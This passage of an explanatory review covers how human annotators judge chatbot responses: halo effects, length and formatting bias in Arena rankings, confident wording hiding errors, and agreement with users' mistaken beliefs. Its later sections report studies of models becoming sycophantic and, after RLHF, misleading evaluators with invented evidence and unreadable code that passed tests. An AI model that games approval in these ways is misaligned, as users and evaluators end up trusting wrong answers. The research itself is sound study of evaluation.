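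Annotators also differ in how they trade criteria off. Pan and colleagues found 23 conflicting pairs on which all four MultiPref annotators agreed about which response was better on each criterion. On seven of these pairs, annotators named opposite overall winners, and on four of the seven, the opposing annotators had given identical strengths of preference on every criterion. None of the 50 comparable pairs without a conflict produced opposite winners. Twenty-three pairs are too few to show how common such splits are, but these are about the clearest cases available of people seeing the same strengths and weaknesses and weighing them differently.

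### What a criterion that usually ties can contribute

Petrova and colleagues found that participants called a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but called an overall tie in 10%. Tie rates for the other criteria fell between these two figures. The rate for communication was 17% to 20% across age groups, and the rate for task performance rose from 32% among participants under 35 to 39% among those aged 55 and over.

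Since a tied criterion can't affect the choice, trust could have influenced only about a third of HUMAINE's verdicts, however much participants cared about it. Trust favored one model while the other three criteria favored the other in only 238 of the 30,425 later comparisons. If every participant had let trust decide those cases, fewer than 1% of all verdicts would have changed. The two-to-one conflicts would add some more. A leaderboard built on the overall verdicts would look much the same whether participants cared deeply about trust or hardly at all.

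Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations for the ties. The models may have become about equally safe, or an open-ended chat may be a poor setting for judging safety. If the models really are equal, a tie is the correct answer. But a participant who never checks the timetable will also mark the day-trip plans as tied on trust, even though the plans differ. Petrova and colleagues recommend conversations designed to raise sensitive subjects or high-stakes decisions, which would make it easier to tell these cases apart.

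Overall ties are rarer than ties on individual criteria, partly because a difference on any one criterion is enough to break an overall tie. Participants still named a winner in 45% of the comparisons where the criteria were evenly split or all tied. When the criteria were evenly split, participants could have given some criteria more weight or seen a larger gap between the models on some of them. If a participant rated the two models equal on all four criteria and still preferred one, the preference must have been based on something those ratings didn't capture.

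### Are the criterion ratings independent evidence?

All these figures rest on the assumption that an annotator first judges how helpful and how truthful each response is, then bases the overall preference on those judgments. But an annotator could also prefer one response first and then rate it higher on every criterion.

Psychologists call this the halo effect. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes it as a rater's overall impression of something influencing the ratings of its specific qualities. The halo effect would make conflicts look rarer than they are. An annotator who loves the hour-by-hour plan might notice the doubtful train but still mark the two plans equal on truthfulness. The dataset would then show A dominating B, with no sign that the annotator had accepted an error in exchange for a better plan.

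Pan and colleagues compared each MultiPref annotator's overall verdict with two sets of criterion ratings: the annotator's own and the average of the other three annotators' ratings on the same pair. They used 2,707 strict verdicts for which both sets showed one response dominating. The annotator's own ratings favored the response the annotator had rejected in 16 cases (0.6%), and the other annotators' average ratings did so in 780 (28.8%).

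Averaging did not cause the difference between using an annotator's own ratings and using other people's. On a slightly smaller set of 2,175 verdicts, Pan and colleagues used the ratings of one other annotator instead of three, and the error rate was 29.9%, compared with 0.6% for the annotator's own ratings. The difference was also not due to a few unusual annotators. Over all their later judgments, 73 of the 80 annotators had a lower error rate with their own ratings than with other people's, and the other seven had the same rate with both.

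This may be a halo effect. If annotators adjust their criterion ratings to suit their overall verdict, those ratings will match it almost perfectly, but other people's will not. The 0.6% would then mainly reflect how consistently people fill in a form, and weights estimated from such ratings would describe how annotators justify their choices more than how they make them.

The other reading is that annotators see different things in the same responses. One may check the timetable when another doesn't, or want a full itinerary that another finds tiring. Each person's verdict then follows from what that person noticed, so somebody else's ratings predict it badly. Pan and colleagues picked out 300 MultiPref pairs on which one annotator's ratings conflicted, and all four annotators agreed about which response was better on each criterion for only 23 of them. Full agreement was rare on other pairs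 too, so conflict seems to depend a good deal on who is reading.

The 28.8% error rate fits both readings. It would be near 50% if other people's ratings were unrelated to the annotator's verdict, so annotators evidently share some perceptions or some tastes. It would help to know how often the other annotators' overall verdicts opposed this annotator's on the same pairs. If that figure were also about 29%, the criterion ratings would add little to what a simple vote shows.

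Other evidence points to some halo. In HUMAINE's pilot study, 514 Americans used chatbots for six everyday tasks and rated them on 30 scales. When Petrova and colleagues tried to sort the scales into five underlying qualities, the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A real correlation cannot exceed 1, and they concluded that the two were "empirically indistinguishable". This could be halo, but a model that reasons well usually does the task well too, and several of the scales meant nearly the same thing.

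The top two rows of the table are also suspiciously consistent. When one response won at least three criteria and lost none, none of the 11,255 strict verdicts favored the other response, nor did any of the 8,138 in the earlier release. People filling in thousands of forms normally click the wrong button occasionally. The quality checks that Petrova and colleagues describe covered lazy or disjointed messages, not inconsistent ratings. Unless someone filtered the data later, participants probably tried to make their five answers agree.

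But the halo effect can't be the whole explanation. If a general impression influenced every rating, participants who nearly always had an overall favourite would not have rated trust a tie two-thirds of the time. Models would also rank about the same on every criterion, yet xAI's Grok 3 came second of the 28 on task performance and eighth on both communication and flow. And the MultiPref annotators who agreed on every criterion but chose opposite winners hadn't adjusted their ratings to match their overall choices.

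Researchers could learn more from the existing MultiPref data by checking whether one annotator's truthfulness ratings correlate more strongly with a second annotator's truthfulness ratings than with the second annotator's helpfulness ratings. If those correlations were, say, 0.4 and 0.1, the truthfulness ratings would reflect something specific to truth that both annotators had noticed. If both were 0.4, the ratings would probably measure little more than general approval.

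A new experiment could have different people rate different criteria, with nobody asked for an overall verdict, so that one person's general impression of a response can't influence its ratings on several criteria. If helpfulness and truthfulness ratings were much less correlated than when one person rates both, the halo effect would be the likely cause of the difference.

Another method is to change something irrelevant and see which ratings change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* did this with a language model as the annotator, adding a line to the prompt that named either a famous or an unknown backer of a business model. The famous names changed the annotations by 12 to 13 percentage points, although a backer's fame was irrelevant to what the annotations were meant to measure. Experiments on human annotators have done the same with confident wording. For the day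 trip, researchers could tidy A's headings without changing any facts and check whether annotators rate the plan as more truthful.

Researchers could test whether annotators disagree because only some of them know that the return train does not exist, by showing half of them a note saying so before they rate. If that is the reason, those who see the note should agree more closely about truthfulness, and some of A's supporters should switch to B. If A's supporters read the note and still rate the two plans as equally truthful, their ratings would be hard to explain except as halo.

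## Do length and formatting dominate?

Length affects Arena's votes far more than any other style feature the site's operators have measured, but there is little sign that it outweighs a response's content. It is also unclear how much of the effect is a bias towards length itself, because longer responses often contain more information.

### Arena's style control

In *Does style matter?* (August 2024), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, tried to explain two surprising results. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked near the top, and Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS suspected that style contributed, so it added four style differences between the two responses to the Bradley-Terry regression, alongside each model's strength. These were differences in length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and in the counts of lists, headers and bold text, as marked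 in Markdown, the typed symbols that chat sites display as formatting. A model's strength then describes how it would do against rivals whose responses matched its own on all four features.

LMSYS measures each difference as a proportion, (A − B) / (A + B). Twenty extra tokens hardly matter when the other response has 500, and the formula gives 0.02. When the other response has only 20, the formula gives 0.33. LMSYS then normalises these proportions so that the coefficients are comparable, and fits the regression with different sets of features:

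| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalising means scaling by the standard deviation, as it usually does, then a response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 56% of the time. A response one standard deviation ahead on lists wins about 51% of the time, and one that far ahead on lists, headers and bold all at once would win only 52%.

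The lower rows of the table help separate the effects of length and formatting, which tend to occur together. The three formatting coefficients add up to 0.211 when the regression leaves out length, but only 0.074 when it includes length. The length coefficient barely changes when formatting is added. If voters mainly liked lists, and long answers happened to have more of them, the length coefficient would have shrunk instead.

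The adjustment changed the rankings a good deal below the very top:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, but five models shared sixth place at the time and many others had similar scores, so a modest loss of points could lower a model's rank by many places. How far a model moves also depends on the style of its responses. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting control than from the length control, even though length has the larger coefficient, presumably because it used less formatting than competing models.

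### Tone, and Arena's present practice

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji counts and tone to the regression. A language model labeled the tone of each set of responses on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Length again had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, followed by headers at 0.029, lists at 0.020 and bold at 0.014. Emoji had a slightly negative coefficient, −0.004. The coefficients for tone were 0.029 for very positive, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. With these features controlled for, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

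These coefficients for tone are small, but very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Part of the discrepancy arises because the win rates do not hold the model or the length constant, so a dismissive response may also have lost for being short or poor. Scaling may account for some of the rest, because a standardised coefficient can understate how much a rare feature, such as a negative tone or a safety gap, matters when it occurs. If negative responses made up 2% of the total and the team scaled tone like the other features, a coefficient of −0.043 would mean a loss of about 0.2 in log-odds whenever a negative response met one with a different tone.

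Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues think this comes from users who asked the chatbot to insult them and enjoyed the result. A single coefficient for tone averages these requests together with all the others.

Arena still controls for style. LLM Reference, a third-party site, lists the style-controlled ranking of 28 October 2026 as the default view on its *Chatbot Arena* page. Since May 2026, the regression has also included terms for two biases unrelated to style, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Both appeared when the site began turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the response on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

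Arena has also replaced tied ranks with a unique rank for each model and a range of ranks it could plausibly hold, which makes it easier to see when a large fall in rank reflects a small change in score. Outsiders can test their own style features because Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

### Scale's Showdown

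Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, found a similar pattern on its own leaderboard. Users of its chat application occasionally see two responses instead of one and can choose the left, the right, both good, or both bad. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a response 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

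A difference of 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 English words, which is very large for a chat response. The win rates also combine the effect of length with the quality of the models that write long responses. To separate the two, Scale added differences in token count, Markdown elements and loading time to its Bradley-Terry regression. Users favoured longer responses, more formatting and, surprisingly, slower loading.

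Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. These two models wrote the longest responses on the leaderboard. Controlling for formatting raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because o3 often returned plain text that looked bare next to other models' responses. No other model moved by more than two places under that control. With all three controls in place, o3 was back in ninth. Formatting can therefore matter a lot for a model that formats its responses unusually, while having little effect on most of the ranking.

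The loading-time result is a reason to interpret all of these coefficients cautiously, since few people enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but accepts that the regression may have missed some other difference between fast and slow responses. The same two explanations could apply to length.

### Winners and losers compared

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took a simpler approach and compared the winning and losing responses in 49,865 Arena votes. Winning responses averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Lists appeared in 38.8% of winners and 31.7% of losers, and bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%. Winners also had slightly more exclamation marks, while emojis and links were rare in both.

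Zhang and colleagues describe these differences as format biases in human evaluators, but the averages can't establish that because they don't control for which of the more than 70 models wrote each response. The stronger models may have written longer, better formatted answers.

To test each feature, the team made 200 pairs of responses that differed only in whether they had that feature. This was a suitable test, but they gave the pairs only to AI judges, not to people. Many of the AI judges strongly favoured bold text.

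Length differences are much smaller in some training data. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, examined the preference dataset that Anthropic released with its 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants. They found that preferred responses were longer by fewer than three words on average. Most pairs contained two responses of nearly the same length, so Anthropic's crowdworkers had little chance to reward length, and the small average difference doesn't show that they were indifferent to it. But a reward model trained on their choices would still have much less length preference to learn than one trained on Arena votes.

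### Length against substance

Arena's regression has no term for accuracy or usefulness, so it can't show whether length outweighs them. Its closest term is model strength, which covers everything about a model that the style features leave out, including whatever voters like about its personality.

Arena rates models on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. At the 2024 coefficient, one standard deviation of length corresponds to about 43 points. The 200 models on LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page range from 953 to 1528, so no plausible amount of extra text would move a model from the bottom to the top. The leading models are much closer together. The 13 models on Scale's board in September 2025 spanned only about 120 points, with 19 points between first and second place, so consistently writing longer answers than rivals could easily decide the order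 there.

Studies of summaries compare length with substance more directly, because researchers can check a summary against the original text. In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) took 5,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and had GPT-4 label the summaries for fluency, invented facts, irrelevant details and other features. They then treated the features as players in a tournament, where each feature found only in the preferred summary beat each feature found only in the other summary.

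Serving the same purpose as the original post ranked first among the features, followed by clarity, matching the post's style, and fluency. Being in the longest quarter of summaries ranked eighth, just behind having no invented facts. But the ranking understates the importance of accuracy, because having several invented facts was the worst feature. In a Bradley-Terry model, the published strengths imply that "no invented facts" would beat "several invented facts" 85% of the time, while "longest quarter" would beat "shortest quarter" 71% of the time. The 71% is probably too high for length alone, since the method counts the effect of the extra content that longer summaries tend to include as an effect of length.

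Annotators' preference for length also depended on the task. They tended to prefer the longest summaries of news articles, a tendency Hu and colleagues attribute to the additional detail about the story. They disliked very short summaries of Reddit posts but did not favour the longest as clearly.

*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to three tasks. Its score for a factor is the number of pairs in which the preferred response had more of it, minus the number in which it had less, divided by the total number of pairs. A score of 1 for length would mean that the longer response always won, and 0 would mean that it won half the time. The team calculated the same score for language models in two ways. In the first, the model chose between two existing responses, as a person would. In the second, it wrote five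 responses meant to earn marks from 1 to 5, and the team checked whether those meant to earn higher marks were longer.

| Task | People's score for length | How often people preferred the longer response | GPT-4o, choosing | GPT-4o, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | 0.257 | 63% | 0.386 | 0.976 |
| Answering questions about academic life | 0.151 | 58% | 0.072 | 0.964 |
| Answering questions from documents | 0.092 | 55% | 0.048 | 0.965 |

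Length was not the leading factor for people in any of the three tasks. For summaries, serving the post's purpose scored 0.596, more than twice the score for length. For the other two tasks, the leading factor was whether the response answered the question, with scores of 0.248 and 0.362. These scores do not hold the other factors constant, so some of the apparent effect of length may be due to content.

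GPT-4o, in contrast, nearly always made a response longer when aiming for a higher mark, whatever the task. It did this mainly when writing responses, and its scores when choosing between them were much closer to people's. In a small follow-up, people often preferred a summary GPT-4o had written for a low mark, because it already conveyed the main point and the version written for a higher mark only added details such as the characters' ages. This is hard to represent with style control, because its single coefficient for length implies that longer is always better.

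None of these studies measures length against substance in ordinary chat, where the balance could be different. Most of the prompts on Scale's board need no more than a school or undergraduate education to answer. Claude's extended thinking mode, which gives the model more time to reason, did better than the standard mode on difficult prompts but only about as well on easier ones. If two responses to an easy question are both correct and complete, annotators may have little besides style to base their choice on. Length could then decide many votes even if it never outweighs a serious difference in substance.

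### Is the preference for length a bias?

A preference for longer responses is a bias if annotators reward the extra words even when they add nothing. Arena's length coefficient can't show whether they do, because the imaginary annotators in the earlier example cared only about accuracy and still produced a coefficient of 0.25, almost exactly Arena's figure. LMSYS similarly notes about its own results that a response that shows its reasoning step by step is likely to be both longer and better, and the regression would attribute some of that quality to length.

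Information probably explains part of the effect of length. Oh and colleagues found that longer responses from language models generally contained more facts. In people's choices between summaries, the number of facts had a score of 0.328, slightly higher than length. For questions answered from documents, the number of facts scored 0.072 and length scored 0.092. Because length and the number of facts rise and fall together and predict choices about equally well, we can't tell from these scores which one people were responding to.

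To tell whether annotators reward length or information, researchers need to vary length while holding content fixed. Response B from the day-trip pair, for example, names three sights and tells the user to check the timetable. One edited version could say the same in twice as many words, and another could use the same number of extra words to give opening hours and walking times. Annotators would be rewarding length if both versions won more votes than the original against the same rival, and by the same amount, but information if only the version with opening hours gained votes.

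*When More Words Say Less* (2026) reports experiments designed to separate length from specificity in image descriptions. Online participants compared original descriptions with edited versions, some of them deliberately wordy. In 2024, LMSYS said it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting in chatbot answers, but the 2025 analysis of tone was still observational.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared participants who read responses with participants who listened to the same responses. Length affected the listeners' preferences less, and they explained their choices more by what suited the user than by the depth of the content. If annotators valued length only for the information it brings, it should have affected both groups about equally, so the difference is some evidence against that explanation. Perhaps a long response looks thorough on a screen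 before anyone has read it. But listeners also can't skim, so a long response takes them longer, and they may forget details that a reader could look back at. The experiment doesn't show how much of the readers' preference for length was a mistake.

Whether favouring longer responses is a mistake also depends on the annotator's instructions. NVIDIA told its annotators to use length only to break ties, and then to choose the shorter response, so rewarding length for its own sake would violate their guidelines. Arena voters have no such instructions, so someone who likes long answers and votes for them is reporting a preference accurately, even if a developer would rather not train a model on it.

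This uncertainty affects what a style-controlled ranking means. The control removes an unfair advantage if the preference for length is mostly a bias, but penalises models for being thorough if the preference mostly reflects information. In the day-trip pair, response A is longer than B and has more headings because it gives an hour-by-hour plan, which is what the user wanted. Style control would attribute part of A's appeal to its length and layout. It would not correct for the nonexistent train, which loses A votes only when voters notice it.

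## Is a confident answer taken for a true one?

An annotator who picks the day-trip plan with the nonexistent train may have missed the error or may not mind it, and the recorded preference is the same either way. Confident wording seems to make people miss more errors. People may also simply like confident wording, though the evidence for that is weaker.

### Forgiving an error and missing it

Suppose a factual error costs a response 2.0 in log-odds when an annotator notices it, and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that annotators notice it a quarter of the time, and that the two responses are otherwise evenly matched. Annotators who notice the error choose the flawed response 12% of the time, and the rest choose it half the time:

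P(flawed response wins) = 0.25 × 0.119 + 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 0.405

Annotators choose the flawed response 40% of the time, and a regression on these choices would give a weight of about 0.39. It would give the same weight for annotators who always notice the error but consider it minor.

A different remedy would work better for each group. If the project pointed out the error to annotators, the flawed response's win rate would fall to 12% in the first group and stay at 40% in the second. If the project instead told annotators to reject any response with an error, the rate would fall to zero in the second group but only to 37.5% in the first, because three quarters of its annotators would still not know about the error.

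A confident tone could help a flawed response either because it makes the error harder to notice or because annotators like the tone itself. If only the first explanation is true, a confident tone should not help a response that has no errors.

### Which errors lower the overall score

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check 900 responses for ten kinds of error. A different group scored the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The responses were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by people or by four language models.

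The ten errors were harmful content, poor grammar or spelling, acting as if the chatbot were a person, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring formatting requirements, irrelevance, false statements, misrepresenting the prompt, and self-contradiction. Hosking and colleagues predicted the overall scores from these errors with a Lasso regression, which sets small coefficients to exactly zero. Refusal lowered the score most, much more than false statements or misrepresenting the prompt did.

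Four kinds of error had no weight at all, probably because each occurred in fewer than 1% of responses.

The low weight on false statements could mean that the scorers missed some of them, or that they didn't care much about truth. A refusal is obvious from the first line, while a false statement can take several minutes to check. The error-checkers agreed less about false statements (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Someone giving a quick overall score would probably mark down every refusal, but only the false statements they happened to catch.

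The checkers also found it hard to judge truth separately from other qualities. As an attention test, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated these responses lower than the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time, so most were paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced responses as false more often, even though they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

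Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a bad first impression influenced the later ratings. Annotators may also have marked some responses as false because they were shown with the wrong prompt, as when a description of a kettle is read as describing the toaster in the prompt. That wouldn't explain why annotators also marked these responses as self-contradictory more often.

### When the same models sound more certain

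In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to the prompts. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to be cautious and uncertain. Because the instructions might change how many errors the models made, the authors checked a subset of the responses themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found false statements at these rates:

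| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the authors found the most. If every report was correct, the crowdworkers caught about 57% of the errors in cautious responses and 9% of those in assertive ones.

The authors' percentages correspond to 6 errors in 48 cautious responses and 14 in 57 assertive ones, counts so small that the assertive responses may not have contained more errors. The authors also knew what they were testing. Still, crowdworkers reported less than a third as many errors in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones, and the authors' figures make it unlikely that the assertive responses were that much more accurate.

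Individual annotators probably noticed more errors than the table suggests. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues combined four annotators' answers by majority, counting a tie as half. If they did the same here, and each annotator independently noticed a quarter of the errors, the combined answers would show only 16%.

Annotators had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of responses and a median of more than £13 an hour, so the typical annotator spent less than three minutes on a pair, which left little time for searching.

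### Why the correlation of 0.68 shows no cause

Hosking and colleagues also had a third group rate how assertive each response was. These ratings correlated strongly with overall quality (0.68), but the correlation would appear even if annotators were indifferent to tone.

One reason may be that better responses come across as more assertive. Annotators were asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and a good response is usually more persuasive than a bad one. Some models may also write both better and more assertively than others. Refusals probably contribute as well. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and a refusal is likely to get low marks for both quality and assertiveness.

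The hidden instructions are better evidence than the correlation because the researchers controlled them. Assertive responses scored slightly higher for quality than those written without an instruction, and cautious ones scored lowest. But the cautious responses were also shorter and more often refusals, so the scores don't isolate the effect of tone.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, isolated the effect of confidence better by changing only a few words. They showed each of 800 participants one moral scenario with a picture, a model's reasoning and its verdict. They planted an omission, contradiction or invented detail in some of the reasoning. They also randomly varied whether the wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely") or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far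 they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

Confident wording lowered the log-odds of reporting an error by 0.49 compared with neutral wording. That would reduce a detection rate of 66%, the average for invented details, to about 55%. In the worked example, detection would fall from 25% to 17% and the regression weight from 0.39 to 0.26, even though annotators cared about errors as much as before.

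Confident wording may have caused the drop by making participants less willing to object to anything, rather than by making them read less carefully. They reported errors in 15.5% of the sound reasoning too.

Agreement and trust hardly changed with tone. This is only weak evidence against the idea that confidence wins approval, because the study was probably too small to detect the effect that missed errors alone would produce. Invented details raised error reports by 51 percentage points and lowered agreement by 0.83 on a seven-point scale. If noticing the error caused all of that fall, an 11-point drop in error reports would raise agreement by only about 0.2, which is close to the margin of error.

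### Crowdworkers and experts

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how much people penalise known errors. They had GPT-4 write several versions of the answers to 40 general questions, some with factual or language mistakes, and edited them by hand where necessary. Then 377 crowdworkers compared the versions in pairs, and 20 experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, compared a sample of 200 pairs. The table gives the Elo points that each change cost a correct answer of about 100 words:

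| Change | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Half the length | 121 | 133 |
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 | 54 |

Wu and Aji's best-known finding, that annotators penalize factual errors less than brevity or bad grammar, holds only for the crowdworkers. Experts penalized several major errors twice as heavily as brevity and five times as heavily as bad grammar. If ties count as half a win, experts would prefer a correct answer to one with several major errors 83% of the time, compared with 59% for crowdworkers.

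The experts compared each version only about 33 times, so the smaller differences in their results could be chance, but a gap of 270 points is too large for that. The crowdworkers weren't clicking at random, because that would have shrunk every number in their column, and they penalised brevity nearly as much as the experts did.

When Wu and Aji asked separately about accuracy, the crowdworkers still rated short answers with several major errors almost as highly as short correct ones, at 955 and 963. They probably missed the errors, because if they had noticed them and forgiven them in the overall comparison, they should have rated those answers much lower when asked only about accuracy.

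Some of the errors were easy to spot. One answer recommended dealing with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Anyone who read this answer closely would have doubted it without using a search engine. The crowdworkers had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting, which is barely enough time to skim two 100-word answers.

The experts' accuracy ratings were close to their overall ratings, so they seem both to notice more errors and to give them a lot of weight. Their choices alone can't show how much noticing errors and weighting them each contribute to the difference from the crowdworkers.

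### Plain statements and hedges

People can accept a plainly stated answer as readily as one that expresses certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people about the capitals of little-known countries and showed them only the opening words of an AI's answer. Participants could rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time, whether the opening expressed certainty or was plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

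Zhou and colleagues also examined datasets used to train models and found that annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty. When the team prompted nine models to show how certain they were, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. An annotator who couldn't check the facts would therefore do better by choosing the more certain answer, although nearly half of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

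Hedges can help people catch errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants read a conversation about placing puzzle pieces and judged the latest move. They accepted 78% of wrong moves when the message about the move was generic and 36% when it was more detailed and hedged, not far above the 30% for participants who could see the board. They also became better at telling right moves from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of every move. But the average correctness rating fell from 78 to 56 out of 100. An assistant trained on ratings like these could lose marks for hedges that helped its users.

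The wording of the hedge matters too. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues on AI answers to search questions. First-person hedges made users' own answers more accurate but lowered their ratings of confidence in the model's answer. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on those ratings.

In interviews and surveys for *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people often treated displayed uncertainty as a cue to check an answer, not as a precise measure of its reliability. An annotator with no time to check might choose the other response.

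### Agreeing with the user

People may also think a response is true because it agrees with them. AI researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistake.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used these features to predict the annotators' choices. No feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred, but GPT-4 judged truthfulness and may have missed some of the same errors as the annotators.

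More recent work finds a weaker pattern. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to measure how far each response endorsed the user's claims. Their measure is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. Equally agreeable responses were the most common case in all three datasets, and the gap depended on whether agreement was appropriate:

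| Comparisons | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Arena voters | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Community Alignment is a dataset from annotators in five countries, designed to study diverse values. Arena's gap of +23.4 for invalid moral and interpersonal claims is the worrying one. The positive gaps for valid claims are fine, since a response should agree with a user who is right.

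One possible reason is that Arena voters judge responses to their own claims. A voter who believes a false claim will see the response that agrees with it as the accurate one, and caring more about truth would make that voter more likely to choose it. Anthropic's crowdworkers also judged conversations they had taken part in, but they played the role of a user and may not have believed what they typed. The datasets also differ in other ways, including the models that wrote the responses, so this comparison can't show whether voters' own beliefs explain the difference.

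Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts stating 266 misconceptions. For each one, they showed crowdworkers without internet access a persuasive response that agreed with it and another that explained the mistake. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. They had no belief of their own to defend, so when they preferred the agreeing response, the likelier explanation is that they didn't recognise the falsehood.

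### Do time, money and sources help?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, recruited more qualified annotators and paid them extra for correct judgments. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged only whether the answer was correct, so no other criterion could outweigh correctness.

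The evaluators approved many wrong answers, and approved more of them after the models were trained by reinforcement learning with human-like rewards. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On the programming task, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed.

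The trained models had become more convincing. In the reading task, they invented better evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were less readable and often passed the few tests annotators wrote.

A later re-examination casts doubt on how the models came to do this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (December 2025), found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 87% of questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was given none of the passage, so the model being trained could gain reward only by making its answers sound correct, and it had little chance to learn to answer accurately.

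Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when Chandna and colleagues used the full passages, a newer model and some smaller fixes. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for approval can encourage models to mislead people, as it did with the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

The flaws in the training don't account for all of the annotators' errors, though. Even before this training, experienced people with a financial reason to be accurate accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers. The reading task was especially hard because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which is too much to read properly in three minutes.

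Annotators may judge correctness better when they have the relevant facts in front of them. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators had the source material available when they compared 96 pairs of answers. They called the two answers equally good in 39 pairs. In 41 of the other 57 pairs (72%), they chose the answer that an AI judge had scored as more correct. That is clearly better than chance, but there was no comparison group without the source material, and the AI judge may have been wrong in some of the 16 disagreements.

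### Matching the remedy to the cause

If annotators miss errors, a project can give them reference answers, source documents or enough paid time to search, or it can hire people who know the subject. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* gave its annotators a reference answer and let them mark a pair "Both bad / cannot judge", so someone who couldn't assess the facts didn't have to choose by tone.

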